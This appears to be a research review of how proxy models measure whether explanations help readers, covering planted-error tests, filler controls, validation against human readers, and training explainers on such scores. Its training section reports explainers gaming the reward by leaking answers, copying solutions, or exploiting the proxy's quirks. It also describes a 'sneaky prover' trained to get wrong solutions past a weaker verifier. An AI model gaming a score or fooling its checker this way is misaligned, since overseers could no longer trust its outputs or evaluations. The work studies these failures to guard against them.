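Without any reasoning, the two models got about 6 percent and 0 percent right. So an explanation with wrong steps but a correct last line would raise accuracy by roughly 90 points or more, almost as much as a flawless explanation would.

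The smaller model could use the steps. In another run with the answer line removed, it solved 58 percent of the problems. But when a firmly worded wrong answer followed the same steps, it gave that answer 87 percent of the time.

Larger models are less likely to follow a wrong answer line placed after correct steps. With an ordinary answer line, Qwen2.5-7B followed it 59 percent of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30 percent, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1 percent. A more strongly worded line raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate to 100 percent.

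The position of the wrong answer also affects how often the reader follows it. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a "Context" header above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2 percent of the time. A tester should plant errors in the steps and in the answer line separately, or remove the answer line from both the sound and the flawed version. Otherwise, the test may show only that the reader copies the last line.

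### Swapping in irrelevant reasoning

An explanation borrowed from another question isn't a neutral baseline, because irrelevant reasoning can do harm.

Li and Goyal tested whether models can recover from irrelevant text, using maths problems that all 15 of their models could solve reliably. They interrupted each model before or during its reasoning, inserted the first fifth of its own reasoning on another problem, and let it continue. On average, the models still solved 75 percent of the problems. Qwen3-1.7B solved 98 percent, while AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary maths benchmarks, solved only 33 percent. A strong benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can recover from this kind of interruption.

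Suppose a proxy model scores 50 percent without an explanation, 55 percent with the real one and 30 percent with one from another question. The real explanation beats the swapped one by 25 points, but it beats having no explanation by only 5. The other 20 points come from the irrelevant text lowering the model's score, so the tester needs to compare the real explanation with both the swapped one and no explanation.

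Asking the proxy model whether an explanation is relevant isn't enough, because a model can recognize irrelevant text and still be misled by it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models with 7 to 70 billion parameters four kinds of unhelpful reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and reasoning that reached a wrong answer. When asked to judge the text, the models usually recognized every kind except the last. But when the researchers inserted the same texts into the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for all four kinds, and the models often carried on with the unrelated question.

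Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones when the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with wrong reasoning and with full-length reasoning about an altered question, but accuracy stayed below what the models achieved when they started from scratch. Evaluators therefore still need to test how the proxy model responds to bad explanations, even if the prompt includes a warning.

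### Gains from length alone

Extra text can help a model even if it contains no information. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3 solved 31.1 percent of a set of systems of equations when it had to answer immediately, and up to 61.0 percent when filler, such as dots or counting, came between the question and the answer. Filler placed before the question didn't help. The model can probably use the extra tokens to do more computation, but only once it has read the question.

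Explanations usually go between the question and the answer. Putting filler of equal length there shows how much of the gain could come from the extra computation. The size of this effect depends on the model and the task. Wang and Wei's encyclopedia passages produced almost no gain, and DeepSeek V3 is far larger than a typical proxy model.

Filler can also make a model much worse. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 percent of four-digit multiplications right after ten worked examples. Adding about 100 tokens of animal, fruit or colour names as filler lowered this to nearly zero. Almost any explanation would look good compared with that filler, so the tester should try more than one kind of filler and keep the condition with no extra text.

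The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes earlier work in which longer steps in the worked examples improved results, and even incorrect rationales still helped if they were long enough. But such examples also change what the model writes, so the benefit may not come from length. The paper itself concludes that content matters rather than length.

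In *Fragile Thoughts*, padding correct solutions with irrelevant remarks, such as speculation about a character's birth year, changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points. The models reading these solutions could write out the remaining steps, so they may have had less use for the extra computation that padding allows. If so, length is most likely to inflate the gain when the proxy model has to answer immediately.

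### Fluency and formatting

A wrong explanation can be as well written as a right one. *From Small to Large* (2026) prints two Qwen models' answers to the same medical question. Both are fluent, confident and about equally long, but they differ on one anatomical fact, which decides the answer. The paper describes this as typical of the wrong answers it collected. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant passage to a task damaged the models' reasoning but left the form of their answers intact.

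Neither paper tested whether good writing makes a proxy model more likely to accept an explanation. A paraphrase test can measure this by having another model rewrite each explanation in a plain style and a polished one, keeping the facts, steps and any mistakes the same. If the polished version brings a larger gain, the proxy model is responding to the style. Including wrong explanations shows whether polish also makes errors more persuasive.

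Someone has to check the paraphrases, since the model writing them may correct a mistake, add the answer or leave out a fact. In Hong and Roth's study, a smoother rewriting of the key evidence helped much less than the quoted sentence, quite possibly because the rewriting had lost some of the information.

Formatting can have an even larger effect. In one of his tests, Garcia replaced the answer line in correct solutions with a neutral sentence. Phi-3-mini got 41 percent right when the sentence was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." and 90 percent right when it was "The calculation above gives the result." With the first sentence, 58 of its 100 answers had the wrong sign. The reasoning was the same in both versions, so the replacement sentence alone accounted for the 49-point difference. To detect effects like this, the tester can vary the headings, bullet points and closing sentence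 while leaving the reasoning unchanged.

### Reading the tests together

Suppose four proxy models each get 50 percent right without explanations and respond to the other conditions as follows. The stated answer has been removed from every explanation.

| What the proxy model gets | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real explanation | 51 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Another question's explanation | 50 | 49 | 70 | 50 |
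| Filler of equal length | 50 | 50 | 69 | 50 |
| Real explanation with a planted error | 51 | 30 | 73 | 70 |

Model A barely responds to any of the texts. It may be ignoring them or unable to follow them. Model C gains almost as much from filler as from a real explanation, so at most 6 of the 25 points it gains depend on the content. A tester who looked only at the first row would think that Models B, C and D had benefited equally from the explanations.

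B and D do respond to the explanation's content. B follows it completely, so a single error makes B score 20 points lower than it would with no explanation. D usually corrects the error, which makes it safer to use in practice. But B is better for exposing an explainer's mistakes, because with D a flawed explanation still earns 20 of the 25 points that a sound one would.

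## Comparing the score with human readers and human ratings

A proxy model usually stands in for people, so the tester has to check its score against human results. The tester can give people the same test and see whether the explanation improves their answers, or ask people how good they think the explanation is. Papers often describe a match with either result as agreement with humans, although an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

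*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* measured both accuracy and confidence. Its 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance even with 700 predictions in each condition. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation sounded persuasive. For example, one noted that the explanation compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. If the researchers had only asked people whether they felt able to predict GPT-4, the explanations would have looked very helpful.

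### People in the proxy model's place

In the same study, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 30 points, far more than they raised the people's, but most of this apparent difference seems to come from the scoring rule. The people had to choose yes or no, whereas GPT-3.5 could decline to guess, and the researchers marked every refusal as wrong. GPT-3.5 guessed on 53 percent of the questions without explanations and on 84 percent with them. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose by only about 2 points, the same as the people's. This comparison is rough, because GPT-3.5 guessed on different questions in the two conditions and a few entries in the published table contradict each other.

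People and models can gain similar amounts from explanations without responding to the same ones. On the questions that both answered, a model reader made the same prediction as the human participant about 60 percent of the time, with or without the explanation. Two readers guessing yes or no at random would agree 50 percent of the time.

Hase and colleagues compared human readers with the proxy model item by item when they checked LAS, their leakage-adjusted score. Three of the researchers took the proxy model's place on 600 items. For each item, one saw only the question, another saw only the explanation, and the third saw both. The explanations came from people and from the T5 system that wrote one explanation per possible answer.

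The researchers and the T5 proxy model agreed fairly well about leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.53 and the same verdict on 468 of the 600 explanations. In most of the disagreements, a researcher could work out the answer from the explanation alone and T5 couldn't. The researchers found that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 classed as non-leaking gave the answer away, so a proxy model can miss leaks that are obvious to a person.

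Agreement was weaker on whether the explanation helped. The table gives the number of items by score, from −1 if the explanation made a correct prediction wrong to 1 if it made a wrong prediction correct.

| T5's score | Researchers: −1 | Researchers: 0 | Researchers: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| 0 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| 1 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

The rank correlation was 0.29, and the scores matched on 58.5 percent of the items, compared with the 49 percent expected by chance given how often each score occurred. When an explanation helped T5, it helped the researchers less than a third of the time, often because they could already answer from the question alone. In one example, John finds his old water hose near his car, and the reader has to choose between a garden shed, a hardware store and a garage. T5 needed the explanation that old hoses are only found in garages, but a person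 presumably didn't. When an explanation misled T5, it usually made no difference to the researchers.

The researchers also compared their own accuracy with T5's when both could see the question and the explanation. The researchers were better at predicting answers that people had given, while T5 was better at predicting answers from models, by 12.8 points on average. A proxy model like T5 may therefore overstate how well a person could predict the explainer. Some of T5's advantage may come from practice, since it had trained on the explainer's answers and the researchers had no training period. But T5 had also trained on the human answers, and it still predicted those less accurately than the researchers did.

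Joshi and colleagues ran a larger test that used the true answer as the target. Five crowd workers answered each question, read a model's explanation and then answered again, and the majority decided the result. These are the percentages for StrategyQA.

| Explainer | Explainer's own accuracy | Wrong before, right after | Wrong after | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
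| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |

T5-Large was the most accurate explainer, but its explanations corrected the fewest mistakes, and people were most often wrong after reading them. The table doesn't show the gain, because the "wrong after" column combines people who stayed wrong with people the explanation misled. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, only 15 percent of explanations led people from a wrong answer to a right one, and 55 percent were followed by a wrong answer.

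The researchers then tried to predict these results with proxy models. For each explanation, they collected about six related questions, such as "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" for the Kremlin explanation. One small T5 model answered these questions without the explanation, and another answered them with it. A question scored 1 if the explanation corrected the answer, 0 if both answers were right and −1 if the answer was wrong with the explanation. The explanation's score, called GEN-U, was the most common of its question scores.

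Theil's U measures the share of the uncertainty about one result that disappears once another is known. It was 0.227 between GEN-U and the human results, but only 0.035 between the correctness of the explainer's answers and the human results. A proxy model's performance therefore gave some information about people's performance, and more than the explainer's accuracy did, but most of the uncertainty remained.

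### What people rate highly

For their second check, Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Each worker saw a question, five explanations in random order (one from a person and four from models), and the answer each explanation supported. After a filter removed careless workers, 902 responses remained.

LAS did not track these ratings. Among commonsense explanations that leaked the answer, the average rating was 2.39 for those that misled T5, 2.65 for those that made no difference and 2.58 for those that helped. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, and ratings did not rise steadily in the other groups either.

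Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. In a regression that held T5's other results constant, explanations from which T5 could recover the answer received ratings 0.21 points higher on the commonsense questions and 0.27 higher on the sentence pairs. This may be partly because workers were told to rate how well an explanation supported the answer, rather than whether it was literally true, and an explanation that clearly supports an answer will often reveal it. Workers were also told to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer, so copying alone probably doesn't explain the higher ratings.

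Pal and colleagues found a closer match between ratings and a model-based measure, though with far fewer explainers. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare each read reasoning for five of ten medical calculation problems. They rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed and how confident they were that they understood it, then ranked the four versions of the reasoning.

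GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B each wrote one version alone. The other two were ensembles, in which two models proposed short continuations and a third repeatedly chose the one it found least surprising. In the best-rated version, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B proposed the continuations and GPT-OSS-20B chose among them. Its average clarity rating was 1.58 points higher than that of GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning.

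The ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than they tracked accuracy. But with only four versions, a random ranking would match the ratings perfectly one time in 24, and an ordinary correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual significance threshold. Accuracy also varied too little to track the ratings well, since the five model readers averaged between 38 and 40 percent with each version once the stated answers were removed. The participants never did the calculations, because many lacked the medical knowledge. The study therefore suggests that people may find reasoning clearer when it leads models to the same answer, but it doesn't test whether that reasoning helps people reach the right one.

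In another study, people gave lower ratings to reasoning that was more useful to models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. The training material contained one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's full traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short program-generated traces that were correct by construction.

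Training on the full traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. But when 100 people rated the reasoning, with 25 assigned to each kind, the full traces got the lowest ratings. The program's traces got the highest ratings overall, though they were among the least useful for training. People rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for the full traces and 4.56 for the program's traces. They rated the mental effort at 4.65 for the full traces and 2.31 for the program's.

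That is good evidence against choosing training material by asking people what they find clear, but weaker evidence about the basic test, because the trained models never read anyone else's reasoning when they answered. A long trace may teach a model to work through more steps, which doesn't help a person who wants to understand one answer. Bhambri and colleagues also didn't measure whether the traces helped people answer questions, so people who disliked the full traces might still have learned from them.

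### Explanations that people wrote

In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) wanted a measure of explanation quality that didn't assume human explanations were good. They gave models explanations that people had written for five existing datasets, and ran no new study with people. The table shows T5's accuracy on four of the datasets. The task in ComVE is to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense.

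| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations only at test time | Explanations in training and at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | 74.6 | 98.9 |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.5 | 64.5 | 87.8 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | 67.6 | 98.1 |
| ComVE | 88.0 | 52.7 | 94.9 |

Before it was trained with explanations, T5 did worse with them than without them on three of these datasets. On ComVE it fell almost to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation confused it, since many of the explanations describe what isn't the case. A person would probably not have this trouble. After training with explanations, T5 gained from them on every dataset, so the low scores in the middle column reflect its earlier lack of training at least as much as the quality of the explanations.

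Their own score, TREU, adds the two changes in accuracy. For ComVE it is (94.9 − 88.0) + (52.7 − 88.0), or −28.4 points, even though the trained reader benefited. TREU ranked the five datasets in the same order for T5 and another model, BART. The plain gain reversed the last two for BART, but that reversal depended on a difference of only 1.4 points.

The ranking matches human opinion on one comparison. In earlier studies, people preferred ECQA's explanations to those in CoS-E, which critics called noisy, and ECQA also scored much higher here. But ECQA's explanations discuss every answer option and are about four times as long as those in the first version of CoS-E. The score doesn't correct for leakage, so T5's near-perfect 98.9 percent may show that it learned to find the answer in the explanations. Yao and colleagues warn that people may not find higher-scoring explanations better.

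### How noise limits a correlation

Noise may be part of the reason the correlation is only 0.29. If researchers measured the same explanations again, the new scores would differ somewhat from the old ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the measurement's reliability, which equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the explanations.

Noise makes each measure vary more without adding anything that the two measures have in common. It therefore lowers their correlation:

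observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.42. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.69.

Human answers can be less reliable than that. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement between their workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.18 before the workers read the explanations and between 0.24 and 0.47 afterwards. If alpha is a fair estimate of one worker's reliability, averaging five workers' answers would raise reliability to about 0.5 before the explanation and 0.6 to 0.8 after it. A score for the change between a worker's answers before and after the explanation contains the noise from both.

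The limit can be severe for a single explanation. Suppose the amount by which explanations raise the chance of a right answer has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so the variance of the real differences is 0.2², or 0.04. If the chance is typically 40 percent without the explanation and 70 percent with it, sampling one answer in each condition adds a noise variance of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.

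reliability with one proxy reply per condition = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.45) = 0.08

reliability with five people per condition = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.45/5) = 0.31

highest possible correlation = √(0.08 × 0.31) = 0.16

So the correlation would be only 0.16 even if each explanation helped people and the proxy model by the same amount. With 100 proxy replies per condition, it would be 0.53. More proxy replies beyond that make little difference, because the correlation is then limited mainly by noise in the human answers.

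In the LAS study, a different researcher filled each role for an item, so the human score was the difference between two people's single answers. That is a very noisy measure, and the correlation of 0.29 might be close to the highest it allows. The low correlation might also reflect real disagreement between people and T5. Someone would have to repeat the human measurements to find out.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. The corrected figure helps testers decide whether two tests measure the same thing, but individual scores are still just as noisy.

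### Comparing explainers or single explanations

A proxy model can rank explainers almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for judging single explanations. Suppose four explainers raise accuracy by 0, 10, 20 and 30 points on average, both for people and for the proxy model. Apart from these averages, how much an explanation helps people is unrelated to how much it helps the proxy. Each explainer writes 500 explanations, and the noise is the same as before, with one person and one proxy reply per condition.

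| What the tester compares | Variance from the explainers | Variance from noise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanations | 0.0125 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Explainers' averages | 0.0125 | 0.0009 | 0.93 |

Averaging 500 scores removes nearly all the noise but keeps the differences between explainers. RORA showed a similar pattern. It ranked four explainers in the same order as crowd workers did, but its scores for single explanations had a correlation of only 0.36 with the workers' ratings.

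A high correlation across explainers supports using the score to choose an explainer, but not to choose the better of two explanations for the same question. The correlation can also come from differences between explainers other than quality. If a proxy model gives 5 extra points to explanations from its own model family, averaging over 50,000 questions will not remove those points. Pal and colleagues similarly warn that agreement between models may not predict what will work for people, because the models may share a bias toward a particular explanation.

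### Designing a validation study

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers check language models that stand in for human participants. Some researchers have people try to tell human responses from model responses, and others report that the model's results fit what experts would expect. A proxy model could pass both checks and still benefit from different explanations than people do. A more relevant check for explanation scores is to give people and proxy models the same explanations and compare their gains.

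Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its score can rank explainers by how much they help ordinary readers find the true answer. It collects explanations of the same 50 questions from each of 20 explainers. The explainers should vary in quality, but mostly within the range that the laboratory expects to compare. Adding a few very bad ones would produce a high correlation between the score and the help readers get, even if the score could not rank explainers of similar quality. With 20 explainers, the correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance.

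Ten people answer each question with each explanation, and another ten answer it without one. Nobody should see the same question twice, because they would remember the explanation they had already read. If each person answers all 50 questions, the study needs 210 people and 10,500 answers. Joshi and colleagues report about 37 seconds per item for short explanations, including both answers. At that speed, the work would take about 108 hours and cost roughly $1,600 at $15 an hour, before fees and screening. Having people read full reasoning traces would cost much more.

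The alternative is to have each person answer before and after reading the explanation, as Joshi and colleagues did. This needs fewer people and keeps differences between them from affecting the comparison, but some people will stick to their first answer, and others will change it just because someone asks again. A control group that answers twice without an explanation would show how often people change their answers for that reason.

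Human readers and the proxy model have to follow the same rules. If people must choose an answer, the model must too. Both should get the same passage, answer options and instructions, and the same chance to practise. The laboratory should also decide in advance how to treat unreadable replies and how much weight to give each set of questions.

Ratings should come from a separate group of people, so that judging an explanation doesn't affect how carefully someone uses it. Some people give higher marks than others, and asking raters to rank several explanations of the same question avoids this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* did this with fact-checks. Researchers can then compare the proxy model's gain, the human readers' gain and the human ratings for each explainer.

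The laboratory can estimate reliability by randomly splitting each explanation's human readers into two groups of five and correlating the groups' results. It can do the same with the proxy model's replies. It should report the correlation across explainers separately from the correlation across individual explanations, with intervals that account for variation in explainers, questions and people. Poché and colleagues' advice to use several model readers and report effect sizes also applies here.

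The score also has to predict people's gains better than simpler measures such as explanation length, the explainer's accuracy or the leakage rate. If it doesn't, running a proxy model adds nothing. A final check on new explainers and new questions would show whether the relationship holds beyond the material the laboratory used to develop the score.

### When the human standard is at fault

A low correlation with human ratings doesn't always count against the proxy model, because a score that matched the ratings perfectly would reproduce their faults. People's confidence in predicting GPT-4 rose much more than their accuracy, and in Hase and Bansal's earlier experiment, students' ratings didn't predict which explanations helped them. Raters also disagree with each other. When Joshi and colleagues asked workers whether explanations had each of eight properties, such as being factually valid,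 concise or new, average agreement was between 0.17 and 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha.

This defence applies only when the score disagrees with human ratings. If people do no better with the explanations that helped the proxy model, the score does not measure help to people, however unreliable their opinions are. Flaws in the ratings also don't show that the proxy model is right, because both can be wrong about the same explanation.

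People's performance is an imperfect standard too. The explanation that misdated the Harlem Renaissance by more than two centuries still led most readers to the right answer about Al Capone. Performance also depends on who takes part. A nurse and a computer scientist will need different things from an explanation of a medical calculation, so a result from one may not hold for the other. If the explanations are for nurses, nurses have to do the calculations in the validation study. Ratings are the right measure of whether users will like the explanations, and a proxy model's accuracy is at best indirect evidence of that.

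## Training models to raise the score

A laboratory may want to train explainers to raise a score that agrees with its human readers, but the training may break that agreement. Researchers validate a score on explanations that nobody wrote to suit the proxy model. During training, the explainer tries many explanations, and whatever helps the proxy model becomes more common, whether it helps for good reasons or bad.

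The easiest way to help the proxy model is often to state the answer. Suppose the proxy model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 from the Kremlin question alone, 0.8 after reading the two areas and 0.99 after reading "The answer is yes". When the score is used only for measurement, one bare answer in a hundred explanations hardly affects the result. But in training, bare answers earn the highest reward, so the explainer may eventually write little else.

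An explainer can also take a shortcut to a higher score by fitting its explanations to how the proxy model tends to respond. During training, it could happen to produce a closing sentence like the one that raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy in Garcia's test, and keep using it.

### Penalising leaked answers

Hase and colleagues anticipated the first problem in 2020, when they tried to train explainers for a higher LAS. One T5 model answered questions and explained its answers, while a second learned to predict those answers. The first model's explanations earned this reward:

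reward = α × P(answer | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation alone)

P is the second model's probability for the explainer's answer, and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term rewards explanations that make the answer predictable, and the second penalizes explanations that give it away even without the question. The reward affected only the explanations, so the explainer couldn't earn more by switching to answers that were easier to predict.

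With α at 0.5, "The answer is yes" gets a reward of 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0. Stating the two areas gets 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the explainer adds that the Kremlin would fit with 17 acres to spare, the two probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.90 and the reward drops to 0.025, although most people would prefer the longer explanation. The penalty therefore discourages clearly stated conclusions as well as bare answers.

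The table shows LAS before and after the training.

| Explainer | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains from the question alone | SNLI | −15.8 | −10.1 |
| Explains from the question alone | CommonsenseQA | −7.1 | −6.3 |
| Explains its answer | SNLI | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Explains its answer | CommonsenseQA | −1.3 | 3.1 |

Only the first change is statistically significant, and it is doubtful because retraining the same explainer with other random seeds had raised its score by more. But the penalty seems to have reduced leakage, since the share of explanations that gave away the answer fell from 86 to 75 percent in the last row.

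These results come from a method that approximates how a small change in wording would affect the second model. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and in one case LAS fell from −1.3 to −9.2.

Hase and colleagues also warn of pragmatic drift, in which two models trained together start to use language in ways that work better between them than for people. Their human evaluations used explanations from models that hadn't played the game, so the results can't show whether drift occurred.

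### Penalising steps the student wouldn't expect

At the Japanese company Sakana AI, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained explainers to write teaching material for other models. The explainer receives a question together with its worked solution, and only has to connect the two. A student model then reads the question and the explanation, and the reward depends on how likely it finds the solution:

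solution reward = average log P(solution token) + α × lowest log P(solution token)

A second formula checks whether the explanation itself makes sense to the student:

step penalty = average KL(explainer, student) + α × highest KL(explainer, student)

total reward = solution reward − λ × step penalty

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At each token of the explanation, the formula compares the next-token probabilities of the explainer, which has access to the solution, with those of a student given only the question and the explanation so far. The researchers set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

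The solution reward alone would favour an explainer that copies out the solution. The step penalty discourages copying, because a student that has seen only the question would give a finished solution a low probability. The "lowest" term reduces the score when the student still gives even one token of a long solution a very low probability. The "highest" term penalises a difficult leap in the explanation, even if pages of easy steps surround it.

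Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen explainer on about 17,000 maths and programming problems, then trained new student models on its explanations. They also tested removing parts of the reward. The scores are the students' averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond, with no explanations provided during the tests.

| What the 7B student trained on | Average score |
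|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.2 |
| Edited traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6 |
| Explanations, full reward | 49.5 |
| Explanations, no "lowest" or "highest" terms | 47.4 |
| Explanations, no step penalty | 34.1 |

The last row shows the explainer exploiting the score. Without the step penalty, it learned to repeat the solution as its explanation, and students trained on this material did worse than students given no further training. Without the "lowest" and "highest" terms, the explanations grew to nearly twice the length of the DeepSeek-R1 traces and became full of repetitive steps.

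The lead over DeepSeek-R1's traces is less certain. Each student answered each question once, so the 2.9-point lead amounts to one AIME problem, four MATH problems and about nine science questions. The 32-billion-parameter students averaged 73.2 against 71.5, a lead of about six questions out of 728. The lead was larger when students trained on only 1,000 examples: 47.4 against 42.4 for the small students and 71.4 against 65.6 for the large ones. Still, DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even a tie would be a good result for a 7-billion-parameter explainer.

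The reward also predicted how well explanations worked as training data. Before the reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had the explainer write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by reward. They then trained one student on the top-ranked explanation for each problem, another on the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89.

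The explanations therefore helped students other than the one that supplied the reward, including much larger ones. But all the students were Qwen models, and the experiments included no human readers. This matters because the step penalty pushes the explainer towards text to which a Qwen model assigns a high probability. The penalty could also discourage the explainer from stating useful facts. For example, a student that doesn't know the size of Disneyland will assign a low probability to "85 acres", even though it needs that fact. This is probably less of a problem in mathematics, where most steps follow from the question.

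### Rewarding traces that another model can finish

Showing only the opening of a trace makes copying harder. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) bases a reward on this approach, in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward.

1. The explainer, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a full solution to a maths problem.
2. A program cuts the solution at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of its length.
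3. A smaller receiver, Qwen2.5-3B, continues from the cut. The receiver itself doesn't learn.
4. The explainer earns 1 point if the receiver reaches the right answer and 0.1 if its own answer is right, plus a small reward for correct formatting.

The comparison model trained on the same problems, but its reward depended only on right answers and correct formatting. The researchers then drew 64 answers per question from each model. They measured average accuracy and how often the most common answer was right. These are the percentages on MATH-500.

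| Explainer | Average accuracy | Majority of 16 answers | Majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| Trained for right answers | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Trained with the transfer reward | 77.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.6 points for a majority vote over 64 answers, but the table lists that gain for a vote over 16. For 64 answers, the difference is 2 points, or ten questions.

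These figures all describe the explainer's own answers. They are weak evidence of whether its reasoning helps another model, because a model can become more consistent without becoming easier to follow. The direct evidence comes from Qwen2.5-3B, which did better when continuing solutions from the transfer-trained explainer, wherever the researchers cut them off between 10 and 90 percent of the way through. But Qwen2.5-3B was also the receiver in training, so the gain may not extend to other models.

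The reward also allows leakage, because an explainer that states its answer in the first 30 percent of the trace always gives it to the receiver. Lee and colleagues found a clear advantage even for very short openings and concluded that these had become more informative, but an explainer that had only learned to reach its answer sooner would produce the same pattern. Dropping every opening that contains the answer, as Roytburg and colleagues did with their prefix curves, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

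The explainer's accuracy depended on which model was the receiver. With Llama-3.2-3B, its average accuracy was 74.0 percent and its majority-of-64 accuracy was 82.0 percent, slightly worse than after ordinary training. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 77.6 and 82.8 percent. An advantage from using a receiver in the same model family as the explainer would explain this, but Llama may have been too weak at maths to give a useful signal. When both explainer and receiver were Llama models, majority-of-64 accuracy was 63.4 percent, compared with 59.8 percent after ordinary training, but average accuracy was 5 points lower.

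### Subtracting what the student already knows

Rewards can also account for how well the student does alone. In *WST*, Ge and colleagues reward a small model for how much its instructions improve a larger model's performance.

Subtracting the larger model's unaided score makes the reward easy to interpret, because a positive reward means the instructions helped, but it shouldn't change what the small model learns. The training algorithm compares several sets of instructions for the same question, and subtracting the same baseline from each doesn't change the differences between them. The subtraction also doesn't discourage leakage. If the small model can solve the problem, it can put the answer in its instructions and receive the full gain. The main protection against this is that the small model is often wrong, so routinely including its answers would lower its reward.

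Ge and colleagues found that instructions from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model helped a 7-billion-parameter one only after the smaller model was trained. Instructions from GPT-4o-mini, a larger model without this training, slightly lowered scores on school arithmetic. The researchers also report improvements for Gemma and Llama students, but don't make clear whether the small model was trained separately with each. If it was, these results don't show that its instructions help models it wasn't trained with.

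Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, use a similar comparison to choose explanations instead of rewarding them. Their method, MoRSD, calculates a ratio called rationale difficulty:

rationale difficulty = perplexity of the right answer given question and explanation / perplexity given the question alone

For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the answer's probability. If an explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, perplexity falls from 2 to 1.25 and the ratio is 0.625. A lower ratio is better. Giving the bare answer instead raises the probability to 0.99 and lowers the ratio to about 0.51, so the bare answer scores better than the explanation on this measure too.

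The danger is smaller here because nobody rewrites the explanations to lower the ratio. GPT-3 wrote several explanations per question, filters for accuracy and variety reduced them to six, and the student trained on the three with the lowest ratios. A bare answer can be selected only if GPT-3 happened to write one. Without the selection by ratio, the smallest student scored 2.5 to 7.2 points lower on five of seven question sets and the same on the other two.

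Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may not reflect whether an explanation is logically sound or useful for teaching. They even keep explanations with mistaken steps if those explanations make the right answer more likely. ChatGPT, as a grader, usually preferred the explanation with the lowest ratio to the one with the highest. This gives the ratio some support, but it is only another model's opinion. Each student model selected its own training material, so testing whether that material is useful more widely would require training a different student on it.

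### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

In a different approach, the weaker model judges whether a solution is right instead of answering the question. Stating the answer then brings no advantage, because every solution states one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* to train models from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic, in repeated rounds.

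1. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger prover writes solutions in one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier accepts. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
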